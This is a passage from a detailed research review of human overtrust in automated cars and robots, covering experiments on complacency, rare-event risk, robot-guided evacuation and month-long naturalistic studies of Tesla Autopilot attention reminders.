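| Early car, attentive driver | 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million miles |
| Better car, attentive driver | 100,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 100 million miles |
| Better car, driver reading | 100,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 200,000 miles |
| Excellent car, driver reading | 10 million miles | 1 in 2 | 20 million miles |

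The better car fails one-hundredth as often as the early one. But a driver who reads at the wheel misses 500 times the share of failures that an attentive driver misses, so reading in the better car is five times as dangerous as paying attention in the early one. The driver who reads is unlikely to learn this from experience, because the chance of going 10,000 miles without an unhandled failure is still 95%, compared with 99% for the attentive driver in the early car.

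The harm from inattention is limited, because a driver can't miss more than all of the failures. Once the automation is good enough, as in the excellent car, even a driver who never looks up is safer than the attentive driver of the early car. The danger is greatest at some level of reliability between those two cars.

Koopman (2019), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this middle range of reliability the "valley of degraded supervision". Paid safety drivers who supervise test vehicles stay alert when the automation fails every few minutes, because they expect another failure soon. When failures are rare but still frequent enough to matter, the drivers lose focus and respond late or wrongly. The most reliable cars fail very rarely and detect most of their own failures early enough to call the driver back. Koopman's curves are hypothetical, but they suggest that companies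 should supervise more strictly as a system goes from immature to moderately good, when they might otherwise relax supervision.

The share of failures that drivers miss also depends on whether the car gives any sign of trouble. Engineers call a failure silent when no alarm accompanies it, so a driver who relies on the car for a warning won't get one. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which the lane-keeping failed silently. Drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

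### Learning from safe experience

Psychologists and sociologists have offered several explanations of why people conclude much more from a clean record than the arithmetic supports.

People give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered 100 students choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, before choosing one to play for money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was taken by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who had sampled.

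The samplers typically stopped after about 15 presses, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would suggest. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this explains the result, since people can't give weight to something they have hardly seen. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) test for an effect beyond sampling error. Sampling error would be enough to explain why the 905 drivers with clean records feel safe. The dispute still matters, because telling drivers the true failure rate should solve the problem if they simply haven't seen the failures, but not if people discount rare events even when they know the odds.

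The gap between learning from odds and learning from experience has held up fairly well. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, by Hertwig and Wulff, reports that it averages 18.7 percentage points when people choose between a risky and a safe option, and 7 points when both options are risky. The figures come from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig.

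Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested how people choose when they are told the odds and also experience the outcomes. Students chose 100 times between two buttons, one that always paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some students read a warning with these odds before they started, while others read it after 50 choices, along with a statement that it had been true from the start.

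In the second experiment, everyone could see what both buttons would have paid, so by the halfway point both groups had the same information. The students with the early warning then chose the risky button 53% of the time, and those with the late warning chose it 80% of the time. In a third experiment, any loss came only at the end, so no one saw one during the game, and the figures were 46% and 71%. A perfectly logical learner would have behaved the same whether the warning or the safe experience came first.

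Barron and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the greater weight people gave an early warning, and between 10% and 30% of it to people's habit of repeating their earlier choices. The early warning seemed to work only when people were already making choices. In a fourth experiment, students only watched the payoffs during the first half, and the timing of the warning made no significant difference. Even those warned early chose the risky button 77% of the time once they began choosing. A warning that a buyer reads weeks before the car arrives may therefore gain little from being early.

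The risky button paid more on average, at 11.5 cents a press, so these students weren't necessarily making a mistake. But when Barron and colleagues fully described both buttons to another 50 students, only about a quarter chose the risky one. This suggests that the students warned late were taking more risk than they would have wanted if they had been given the full description.

The stakes were small, but a similar pattern appears in medicine. Barron and colleagues cite a study of cisapride, a stomach drug that received the strongest US safety warning in 1995. Use fell by 17% among first-time patients and rose by 2% among repeat users. The repeat users may have differed in other ways, such as how much the drug helped them.

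### Complacency, deviance, drift and compensation

People can become complacent without calculating the risk. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on people who monitor automated systems and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for their attention. Someone may watch a reliable machine well enough until they have other work to do, and only then start to miss failures. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that experts are as subject to complacency as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. On this account, a driver's phone is a large part of the cause of complacency, and it is a mistake to look only at the driver's beliefs about the car.

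The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in The Challenger Launch Decision (1996), a book about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers came to accept a little damage and then more. Vaughan found that they were mostly following the rules, and that the group's idea of normal had changed.

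In the case Vaughan studied, the record contained many warning signs, but people had stopped seeing them as warnings. Something similar may happen when owners come to regard sudden braking for no reason as one of the car's quirks. Vaughan was explaining how groups change their standards, so the theory fits a community of owners who trade such stories better than it fits a single driver.

Risk Management in a Dynamic Society (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, puts more emphasis on effort and money. It describes work as movement within a space that has three edges. At one edge the business fails, at another the workload becomes unbearable, and at the third people lose control of the hazard. Pressure to save money and effort pushes people away from the first two edges and so towards the third. Where there are several layers of protection, breaching one usually has no visible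 effect, so nobody can tell how close the third edge is. A driver could come to watch the road less in this way without trusting the car more, because watching an empty road is tedious and looking away briefly usually has no visible effect.

Risk compensation is the idea that people respond to a safer environment by taking more risks. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed the strongest version, risk homeostasis, in 1982. He argued that people have a level of risk they are willing to accept and adjust their behaviour to stay near it. In his theory, if cars become safer, drivers will go faster or pay less attention, and accidents will return to about their old level unless people come to want less risk.

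The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans compared this theory with accident data in 1986 and rejected it. Deaths per mile have fallen greatly over the decades, which is hard to explain if drivers cancel out every improvement. Wilde replied that the theory concerns risk over time and across a population, not risk per mile. Critics also complain that no one can measure the target level separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which makes the theory difficult to disprove.

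The claim that people partly offset safety measures by taking more risks is easier to defend. James Hedlund's 2000 review of the evidence concluded that people sometimes compensate this way, and are more likely to when they notice the measure, it affects them, they have something to gain and they are free to change their behavior. Steering automation meets the first three conditions for any driver with a phone, who could use it while the car steers. Whether drivers are free to do so depends on the system's safeguards.

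*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports experiments on a related question, in which students earned money by inflating a balloon on a screen and lost it if the balloon burst. When a computer did the pumping, they stopped earlier, after an average of 14.8 pumps compared with 17.0 by hand. This doesn't count against Wilde, because the automation didn't make the balloons any safer. In another experiment, a warning appeared about halfway to the bursting point on 20%, 50% or 80% of trials, and students knew the percentage. They pumped 32.5, 34.6 and 37.4 times respectively, but the number of burst balloons did not change significantly.

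That looks like compensation, since the students used better warnings to earn more rather than to be safer. But a student who sees the warning knows that the balloon can take about as many more pumps as it has already had, so going further is also a sensible use of the information. Chen and Zhang attribute part of the effect, about a fifth by their figures, to how much control the students felt they had.

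### Where the theories disagree

These theories can all be true of the same driver. They differ most clearly in what they imply about changing the driver's behaviour.

| Theory | What should reduce risk-taking | What should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Underweighting of rare events | Meeting a failure, or a realistic simulation of one | Written odds that arrive after months of safe use |
| Complacency | Removing the competing task | More practice with the system |
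| Normalization of deviance | An outsider who applies the original standard | Another minor fault of a familiar kind |
| Drift | Making the edge visible, or making attention less tedious | A safety campaign, once it has ended |
| Risk compensation | A reason to want less risk | A safety improvement that drivers notice |

Near misses help distinguish between some of these explanations. If people learn from the outcomes they have seen, a fright should make them more careful for a while, with the effect fading as they drive more miles safely. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study in which drivers were markedly less likely to speed in the two months after a severe collision. Normalization can have the opposite effect, because a driver whose car swerves and recovers may conclude that the car handles trouble well and feel safer than before.

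An unannounced software update that made the car much more reliable would distinguish between other explanations. Under risk compensation, drivers would behave as before until they noticed the improvement. Under Rasmussen's account, they would keep drifting toward inattention whether or not they noticed, because looking away would still save them just as much effort. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, the update would do the most harm to drivers who had another task to do.

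Interviews can't settle much of this, because people who have drifted, people who are complacent and people who underweight rare events would all probably say that nothing has gone wrong.

### When ignoring a boundary is reasonable

The first argument in the user's favor is that the rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, not a best estimate. An excellent car and a mediocre one get the same figure if they have the same clean record. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that drug regulators' use of the rule can make side effects that nobody has observed look more frequent than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures.

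Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and that analysts should use everything they know. Bayesian statisticians do this by starting with a prior, a statement of what they believed before seeing the data. Without real information, the choice of prior is rather arbitrary. After 10,000 miles without a failure, one standard "neutral" prior gives an estimated failure rate of one per 10,000 miles, and another gives one per 20,000. But a driver does have some real information, because the car passed its maker's tests and other people have driven the same model a very long way.

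Aviation relies on this kind of reasoning. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an aircraft type that may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime but has made only about a thousand test flights before certification. Those tests can't show that it will fly safely for decades, but together with assurance from the design process, they may justify confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months are trouble-free, they support confidence in the next six, with more aircraft. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar schemes for releasing autonomous vehicles in stages.

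A driver who looks away for two seconds, then five, then ten is proceeding in stages, as with the aircraft, but on weaker evidence. Each stage for the aircraft rests on the record of a whole fleet, while the driver has the record of only one car. The driver will also miss a larger share of failures with each longer glance, so miles driven without trouble using two-second glances are weak evidence that ten-second glances are safe.

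Some boundaries may still be too strict for some drivers, because a single rule has to suit the worst drivers and the worst roads. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving under certain conditions, and a driver who does the same in another car while watching the road is not obviously reckless. Drivers also adjust to conditions to some extent. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites studies in which drivers using automation were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse.

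Showing that a boundary is too strict would require comparing drivers who cross it with drivers who keep to it, on the same roads and with the same software, and counting unhandled failures as well as crashes. By the rule of three, it would take about three million miles of driving across the boundary without an unhandled failure to show that such failures happen less than once per million miles. A manufacturer with records from many cars could collect that evidence, but one driver could not. The count would also have to include harm to pedestrians and people in other cars, who gain nothing when the driver reads email and have not agreed to the risk.

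## Controlled experiments on overtrust

A driver can't tell much about how often a car fails from their own clean record. Researchers who control when a machine fails can test whether people rely on it less after seeing it fail, and whether they stop checking it after seeing it work.

### Following a faulty robot

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher first led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway outside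 with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it.

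Georgia Tech counted 42 volunteers in total. Those outside the main experiment took part in small exploratory tests in which the robot failed more seriously. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, but some people still followed it later. In another, the robot directed people towards a dark room during the emergency, with furniture blocking the way. People questioned the robot, but some still went where it pointed. These groups were too small to give reliable percentages.

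Most participants said afterwards that the robot seemed to know more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' worry that people seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" despite its mistakes, which would suggest that the words on its side influenced them more than its performance did.

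The result is less striking than it sounds, because the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come in by, so leaving by the back was sensible even for someone who distrusted the robot. A control group that met the smoke without a robot would have shown how many people would have gone that way anyway. Since everyone followed, the experiment also can't show whether the robot's mistakes lowered trust. At 95% confidence, 13 followers out of 13 is compatible with up to 21% of people refusing to follow a robot that had got lost.

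People don't always follow robots in evacuations. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites a simulated evacuation by Boukas and co-workers in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot.

### The dormitory robot

Serena Booth, then a student at Harvard, tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. *In automation we trust* (Zewe, 2016) describes how she spent a month driving a knee-high, remote-controlled robot up to students outside keycard-access dormitories and having it ask to be let in. People who were alone agreed in 19% of trials, and groups agreed in 71%. When the robot carried cookies and posed as a courier for an invented company, people who were alone let it in 76% of the time. When it was inside and asked to be let out, people who were alone agreed in 40% of trials, which was not significantly different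 from the 19% for letting it in.

The experiment had 72 trials with 108 people, or about 18 trials for each of the four arrangements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The cookies made too large a difference to be explained by chance.

Of the 108 people, only one asked whether the robot had card access. Fifteen suspected that it might be a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Their behaviour is hard to explain if they seriously believed this when they opened the door. But Booth interviewed people afterwards, and people asked about danger may remember a passing thought as a suspicion.

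Opening a door is also weak evidence of trust. One woman let the robot in because she wanted a video for Snapchat, and others may have been polite or curious. The effect of the cookies is more informative, because they gave the robot an apparent reason to be there without showing that anyone had authorised it. The label on the evacuation robot may have worked in the same way. In both cases, people seem to have accepted the machine's apparent purpose without asking whether it was fit or allowed to do the job.

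### Checking less as successes add up

Participants in these two experiments were new to the robots, whereas car owners have months of experience with their cars. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, tried to reproduce the effect of such experience in a single session. They asked 110 people, mostly students, to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. On each of the 28 days, participants chose between a day in the jungle, which meant watching an interesting video, and a dull car trip to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

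| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks that week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 cats had died. Pet owners lost slightly fewer cats than other people (51% versus 63%), but the difference was not significant.

Before the trip, each participant had also watched a video of the robot either preparing a meal correctly or failing to, and had read either good or bad customer reviews. Participants who saw the robot fail initially trusted it much less than those who saw it succeed, with average trust of 3.5 compared with 6.5. After one week of successful feeding, the gap had shrunk to less than a point. Neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked or how many cats died.

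Participants took a chance with the cat from the beginning, and a bigger one as the robot's successes added up. The cat could survive two and a half days without food, so checking every second day, or 3.5 times a week, would have caught any run of failures in time. Participants averaged slightly fewer checks than that even in the first week. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge the objection that anyone would trust a machine that had worked so many times. But 21 successful days rule out only a daily failure rate above about 13%, and the cat needed more reliable feeding than that.

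The week 4 count of checks includes days before the first failure, so the small rise doesn't mean that people dismissed the failures.

### Saying one thing and choosing another

In the cat experiment, a bad demonstration lowered people's stated trust without making them check significantly more. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) found a similar split among 42 students who watched videos of a simulated Level 3 car. Half began each session with ten videos of the car coping with a hazard, and the other half with ten of it failing. Everyone then watched 20 more, and the car failed in one, four or six of them, depending on the session.

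The students rated their trust after each of the 20 videos. The researchers also paused each video before the outcome and asked whether the student wanted to take over. After showing what the car did, they asked whether the student wanted to change that answer.

Trust ratings adjusted quickly. In the session with one failure, students who had just watched ten failures rated the car 1.8 out of 7 for those videos and 3.9 for the next one. Over the 20 videos, average ratings followed the car's success rate, and the first ten videos made no significant difference. The answers about taking over, by contrast, differed according to the first ten videos and did not change significantly with the car's success rate.

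Ayoub and colleagues call these answers behavioural trust, although the students watched videos and did not drive. One of the two measures is also hard to interpret because it reflects skill at predicting failures as well as willingness to rely on the car. It counts how often students wanted to take over when the car was about to fail, or didn't want to when it was about to succeed, so a student who correctly foresaw a failure was scored as "agreeing" with the car. The car failed only in bad weather, which may have given students a clue, although the researchers also put bad weather into three of the successful videos to make the clue less reliable.

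The experiment suggests that first impressions outlast changes in stated trust. Ayoub and colleagues mention an earlier study by Yin and co-workers in which the two kinds of measure moved together, so the split may depend on how researchers ask. The split is still a reason to be cautious about surveys in which owners say that an alert or a bad experience made them trust a car less.

### Watching the hazard and still crashing

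In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested whether keeping drivers attentive is enough for them to avoid a hazard. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path.

The researchers explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object while looking at it.

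Phone use can't have caused these crashes. To avoid a crash, a supervising driver has to see the object, realise that the car won't deal with it, and act. Good attention only guarantees that the driver sees the object. A driver who has watched the car handle everything for half an hour may see it and wait for the car to brake. At 60 miles an hour, the car travels 176 feet during a two-second wait.

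A driver who isn't looking needs something to bring their eyes back to the road, but a driver who expects the car to brake may already be looking. A camera that tracked where these drivers were looking would not have detected a problem. The benefit of keeping an attentive driver may also be smaller than it seems. The invented figures in the previous section assumed that such a driver misses one failure in a thousand, but these drivers missed more than a quarter.

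The researchers designed the event to be difficult, so the 28% isn't an estimate of what happens on roads. Some drivers may also have reasonably decided that a garbage bag wasn't worth swerving for, but the other object was a stationary car, which is hard to dismiss as harmless.

### Expectations that drivers bring with them

Half an hour of flawless driving is one source of false expectations. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) looked for other sources in *Mind Over Matter*, a study of 16 drivers on a public highway near Gothenburg. The car was a modified Volvo with a real Level 2 system and what appeared to be a Level 3 system. A driver hidden in the back controlled the car whenever the Level 3 mode was on. All the participants already owned cars with adaptive cruise control.

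The researchers explained both systems by email and again in the car. They told participants that they remained fully responsible at Level 2, and that Level 3 would be available only on certain stretches of highway, when the car offered it. During a drive of about 45 minutes, the researchers counted 64 errors:

| Error | Example | Cases | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing something the system did not call for | Trying to switch on Level 3 where it wasn't available | 37 | 5 |
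| Confusing the modes | Letting go of the wheel at Level 2 | 25 | 8 |
| Failing to do something required | Not taking over properly when the car asked | 2 | 2 |

Some participants had read about automated cars and expected this one to do the same things. Others assumed it would work like the cruise control in their own car. One participant, TP05, concluded that "You can use it anywhere, everywhere", despite the briefing.

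Each participant used two displays, an older one and one redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Participants made 31 errors with the older display and 33 with the redesigned one. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was what drivers believed beforehand, and that better displays alone won't fix it.

That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Five people accounted for all 37 errors in the largest group, so the totals are weak evidence about drivers in general. The researchers also assigned each error a single cause based on what drivers said, using categories from Novakazi's earlier work. Many of the errors were not overtrust. Several drivers kept holding the wheel and watching the road at Level 3, when they no longer had to, which is overcautious if anything. The study is better evidence that people forget or override a briefing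 within the hour than that they trust cars too much.

### Does feeling safe follow the ride or the danger?

If a smooth ride is enough to make people feel safe, that feeling is a poor guide to how safe they are in a partly automated car, because the car can drive smoothly towards an obstacle it hasn't detected.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, it also steered without warning towards a motorcyclist and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. After each trial, drivers rated how safe they had felt.

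Drivers felt safer in trials where the car's path was smoother. They also felt safer when the car had spent longer in the oncoming lane, although this does not indicate safe driving. The researchers did not find a similar link between how safe drivers felt and how close the car had come to hitting the motorcyclist.

These results are exploratory, because the researchers had not predicted them and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With seven ratings and nine measures of driving, there are 63 possible links, and about three would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. The simulator didn't move, so drivers could see a jerky path but not feel it. A jerky path may also have been a sign of real danger, because swerving sharply to miss a motorcyclist makes the path jerky.

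There was also some evidence that drivers' sense of safety tracked the actual danger. In the simulator, the driver and the car either steered together all the time, or the driver took over by turning the wheel firmly enough. Steering together left more time before a collision, and drivers rated it as safer, although that rating also comes from the exploratory analysis.

In the planned analysis, drivers felt more in control in trials where they reacted later to the car's failure, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction calls for a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. If this holds up, drivers who feel safe because they can take over at any time could be misled by their sense of control.

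*Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) studied a robot that carried people in a mock medical rescue. Of the 61 participants, 31 rode on the robot as casualties and 30 stood nearby as bystanders. A safety index calculated from the robot's distance and speed was higher for people who felt calm and thought the robot was predictable. Among casualties, the index's correlation with feeling relaxed was 0.69.

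However, the index depends partly on participants' ratings of how safe they felt. The formula takes the distance between person and robot, subtracts the robot's stopping distance and a minimum gap, divides the result by a standard safe range, and raises it to a power, ρ. The researchers chose ρ for each participant so that the index matched that person's ratings. The index is therefore not an independent measure of danger, and the correlations mostly show that people who felt calm also felt safe.

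Fitting the index this way may also have produced a misleading result. The casualties' index fell from 0.88 to 0.83 between the first and second trials in each mode, and Pandey and colleagues concluded that repeated rides made people feel less safe. But the casualties' ratings of their safety rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. These ratings are more direct evidence than the index, and they suggest that people grew more comfortable with repetition, as the imaginary cat owners did.

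In a second version of their balloon game, with 43 students, Chen and Zhang kept the balloons equally likely to burst and varied only how much control students had over starting the pumping, which the computer always did. When the computer started by itself, students let it pump 20.5 times on average before stopping it. When they chose when to start but not which key to press, they let it pump 21.7 times and reported feeling more in control. The effect is small, and students rated control rather than safety, but they took slightly more risk for a reason unrelated to the hazard.

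Together, these studies modestly support the idea that smoothness, predictability and a sense of control make people feel safe whether or not they are, but none tests it directly. A direct test would vary the ride and the danger separately, for example by comparing a smooth car that follows too closely with a jerky one that leaves plenty of room.

### Do participants think the experimenter will protect them?

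People in experiments may take risks that they would avoid elsewhere because they assume that a university won't let them get hurt. In *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965), Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid and throw the acid at an assistant. Hidden precautions made these tasks harmless. Five of six hypnotised participants did everything they were asked, but so did all six who were only pretending to be hypnotised. They said afterwards that they had felt sure someone had made the tasks safe.

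The objection is a serious problem for the test-track study. A driver who sees a stationary car ahead and doesn't brake may be trusting the automation, or may be trusting Victor and colleagues not to let a volunteer have a dangerous crash. The driver's behavior would look the same either way. The objection also affects the cat experiment, where the dull car trip was real but no cat actually died. Participants said they would have behaved much the same in real life, but people don't always predict this well. George and colleagues say their simulator may have made drivers feel safer and take more risks than they would on a road.

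Feeling protected doesn't fully explain why people followed a faulty robot. If it did, they should have followed it most readily where they were obviously safe. Yet in the Georgia Tech team's earlier studies, which used computer simulations, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. They followed one only when there was smoke in the hallway. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. Ullrich and colleagues add that people in danger may be glad to hand over responsibility.

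Trust in the experimenter may also resemble the trust people place in manufacturers and regulators outside the laboratory. The evacuees who thought nobody would program a robot to mislead them were trusting whoever built it. A car buyer may similarly assume that a manufacturer couldn't sell a dangerous system or that a regulator would have stopped it. To that extent, the experiments reproduce a real cause of overtrust. But a volunteer has better grounds for feeling safe, because an ethics board has usually approved the experiment and someone is standing by to stop it.

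The experiments differ in how much room they leave for this assumption:

| Experiment | Did people know they were in a study? | What they stood to lose, as far as they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Staged fire | Yes, but nobody had told them about the fire | Their safety |
| Dormitory robot | No | The security of their building |
| Imaginary cat | Yes | Nothing real |
| Videos of a Level 3 car | Yes | Nothing |
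| Test track | Yes | A collision on a closed track |
| Highway near Gothenburg | Yes | A crash in real traffic |
| Balloon game | Yes | A little money |

Booth's design deals with the problem best, because people who don't know about an experiment can't rely on the experimenter. It leaves other explanations open, since a student at Harvard might guess that a small robot belongs to another student. Concealing only the emergency, as in the staged fire, is next best, if researchers ask participants afterwards whether they believed the emergency was real. Wagner argues that evacuation research has to include realistic trials with real robots, because calm people in a laboratory may not behave like frightened people in a burning building.

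Students in the balloon game had a reason to be careful because they could lose real money, even if they trusted the experimenters completely. The sums were tiny, though, and people may treat the risk of losing a few cents differently from the risk of injury.

Comparing groups within an experiment also reduces the problem, because if everyone feels equally protected, that feeling can't explain why one group behaves differently from another. We can therefore learn little about real pet owners from the 58% death rate among imaginary cats, but the fall in checking as the successes added up is more believable. A comparison fails if people feel so protected that they all do the same thing, which may have happened in the staged fire.

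For cars, the most promising design may be the hidden driver that Novakazi and colleagues used. Participants thought a machine was driving them through real traffic, while the hidden driver could step in. The researchers staged no dangerous failures, but staging a small one, such as drifting towards the edge of an empty lane, would show whether drivers who say they are ready to take over actually do so.

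## Month-long observation of drivers on the road

Most experiments on overtrust lasted an hour or less, too short to show how people use a car once they are familiar with it. Researchers have also lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras and recorded their driving for weeks. The video shows whether drivers pay less attention with the automation on, as many owners say they do, and whether this gets worse with practice.

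### How the studies work

In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers make their ordinary trips with no researcher in the car and no tasks to perform. Much of the evidence on partial automation comes from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, Fridman describes Teslas, Volvos, Range Rovers and Cadillacs that some drivers drove for a month and others for over a year. Cameras film the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead. Other equipment records the car's location and internal data, including whether the automation is on.

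People then watch the video and label where the driver is looking, what the driver's hands are doing and any other activity. Labeling is slow, so researchers often label only selected clips, and their choice of clips limits what they can conclude.

Video is useful because other records miss much of what drivers do. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compares police reports with data from safe-driving phone apps. Drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes, but police recorded phone use in less than 1% of them.

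### Fourteen newcomers to Autopilot

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The data cover 1,233 trips and 3,858 attention reminders, or about one reminder every three miles.

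At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through its steering-wheel sensor, not the cabin camera. When the sensor detected too little force for too long, Autopilot began a sequence of alerts.

| Stage | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a message asking for a slight turning force, and a flashing blue light | Nothing | Stage 2 follows within about 15 seconds |
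| 2 | The icon turns red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Stage 3 follows within about 10 seconds, usually much sooner |
| 3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | Stage 4 follows almost at once |
| 4 | A large red icon and a message that automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | A continuous tone | The car slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot |

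The car did not always go through every stage. In three cases it went straight from the silent first stage to the last one.

About 98% of the reminders ended at the first stage, after three seconds on average, usually because the driver nudged the wheel. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. Four drivers accounted for all the lockouts, and one of them had 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases only two seconds after losing it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that drivers may not have seen or understood the lockout message.

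### Fewer escalations, more reminders

Over the month, drivers set off more alerts but let fewer of them escalate. The rates below are estimates that account for differences between drivers, while the lockout figures are simple counts.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
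| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

First-stage reminders rose by 26% (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%), and escalated alerts fell by 64%. Escalated alerts were rare, so the estimate of their fall is less precise, with a range of 23% to 83%.

The researchers also labelled what drivers did during each alert and for up to ten seconds before and after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Time spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did time spent on phones, food and other activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

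The evidence is mixed for Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that drivers learned to respond faster. The average first-stage reminder got shorter, from 3.5 seconds in week 1 to 3.1 in week 4. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel still took 2.8 seconds to put one back in week 4, the same as in week 1. Some of the improvement may have come from drivers who already had a hand on the wheel and had learned what the sensor would accept.

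A reminder was poor evidence that a driver had let go of the wheel. In 52% of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began. Drivers also had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video.

Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in week 1, but only 43% in week 4. Combined with the weekly rates, this suggests that reminders to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles, while those to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to about 140. If the clips with usable video are typical, the 26% rise in the overall reminder rate greatly understates how much the drivers' behavior changed.

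### What the drivers learned

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes many of these drivers as having mastered the timing of the reminders. IIHS president David Harkey complained that such a system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

The evidence that drivers learned the timing is indirect. A driver who knew exactly when the reminder was due could nudge the wheel just before it and would get fewer reminders, but these drivers got more. They seem to have learned that the first stage was silent, carried no penalty and usually left plenty of time to respond, so they could let go of the wheel until the light flashed. Some Australian drivers similarly used their blind-spot indicators as a replacement for checking. The researchers who surveyed owners for IIHS guessed that reminders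 teach people how long they can look away, and this behavior supports that guess.

Most reminders in week 1 went to people who were already touching the wheel, so some of the fall in escalations may have come from newcomers learning how firmly to turn it rather than paying more attention. The fall in lockouts is also weak evidence about drivers in general, because one person accounted for three-quarters of the lockouts.

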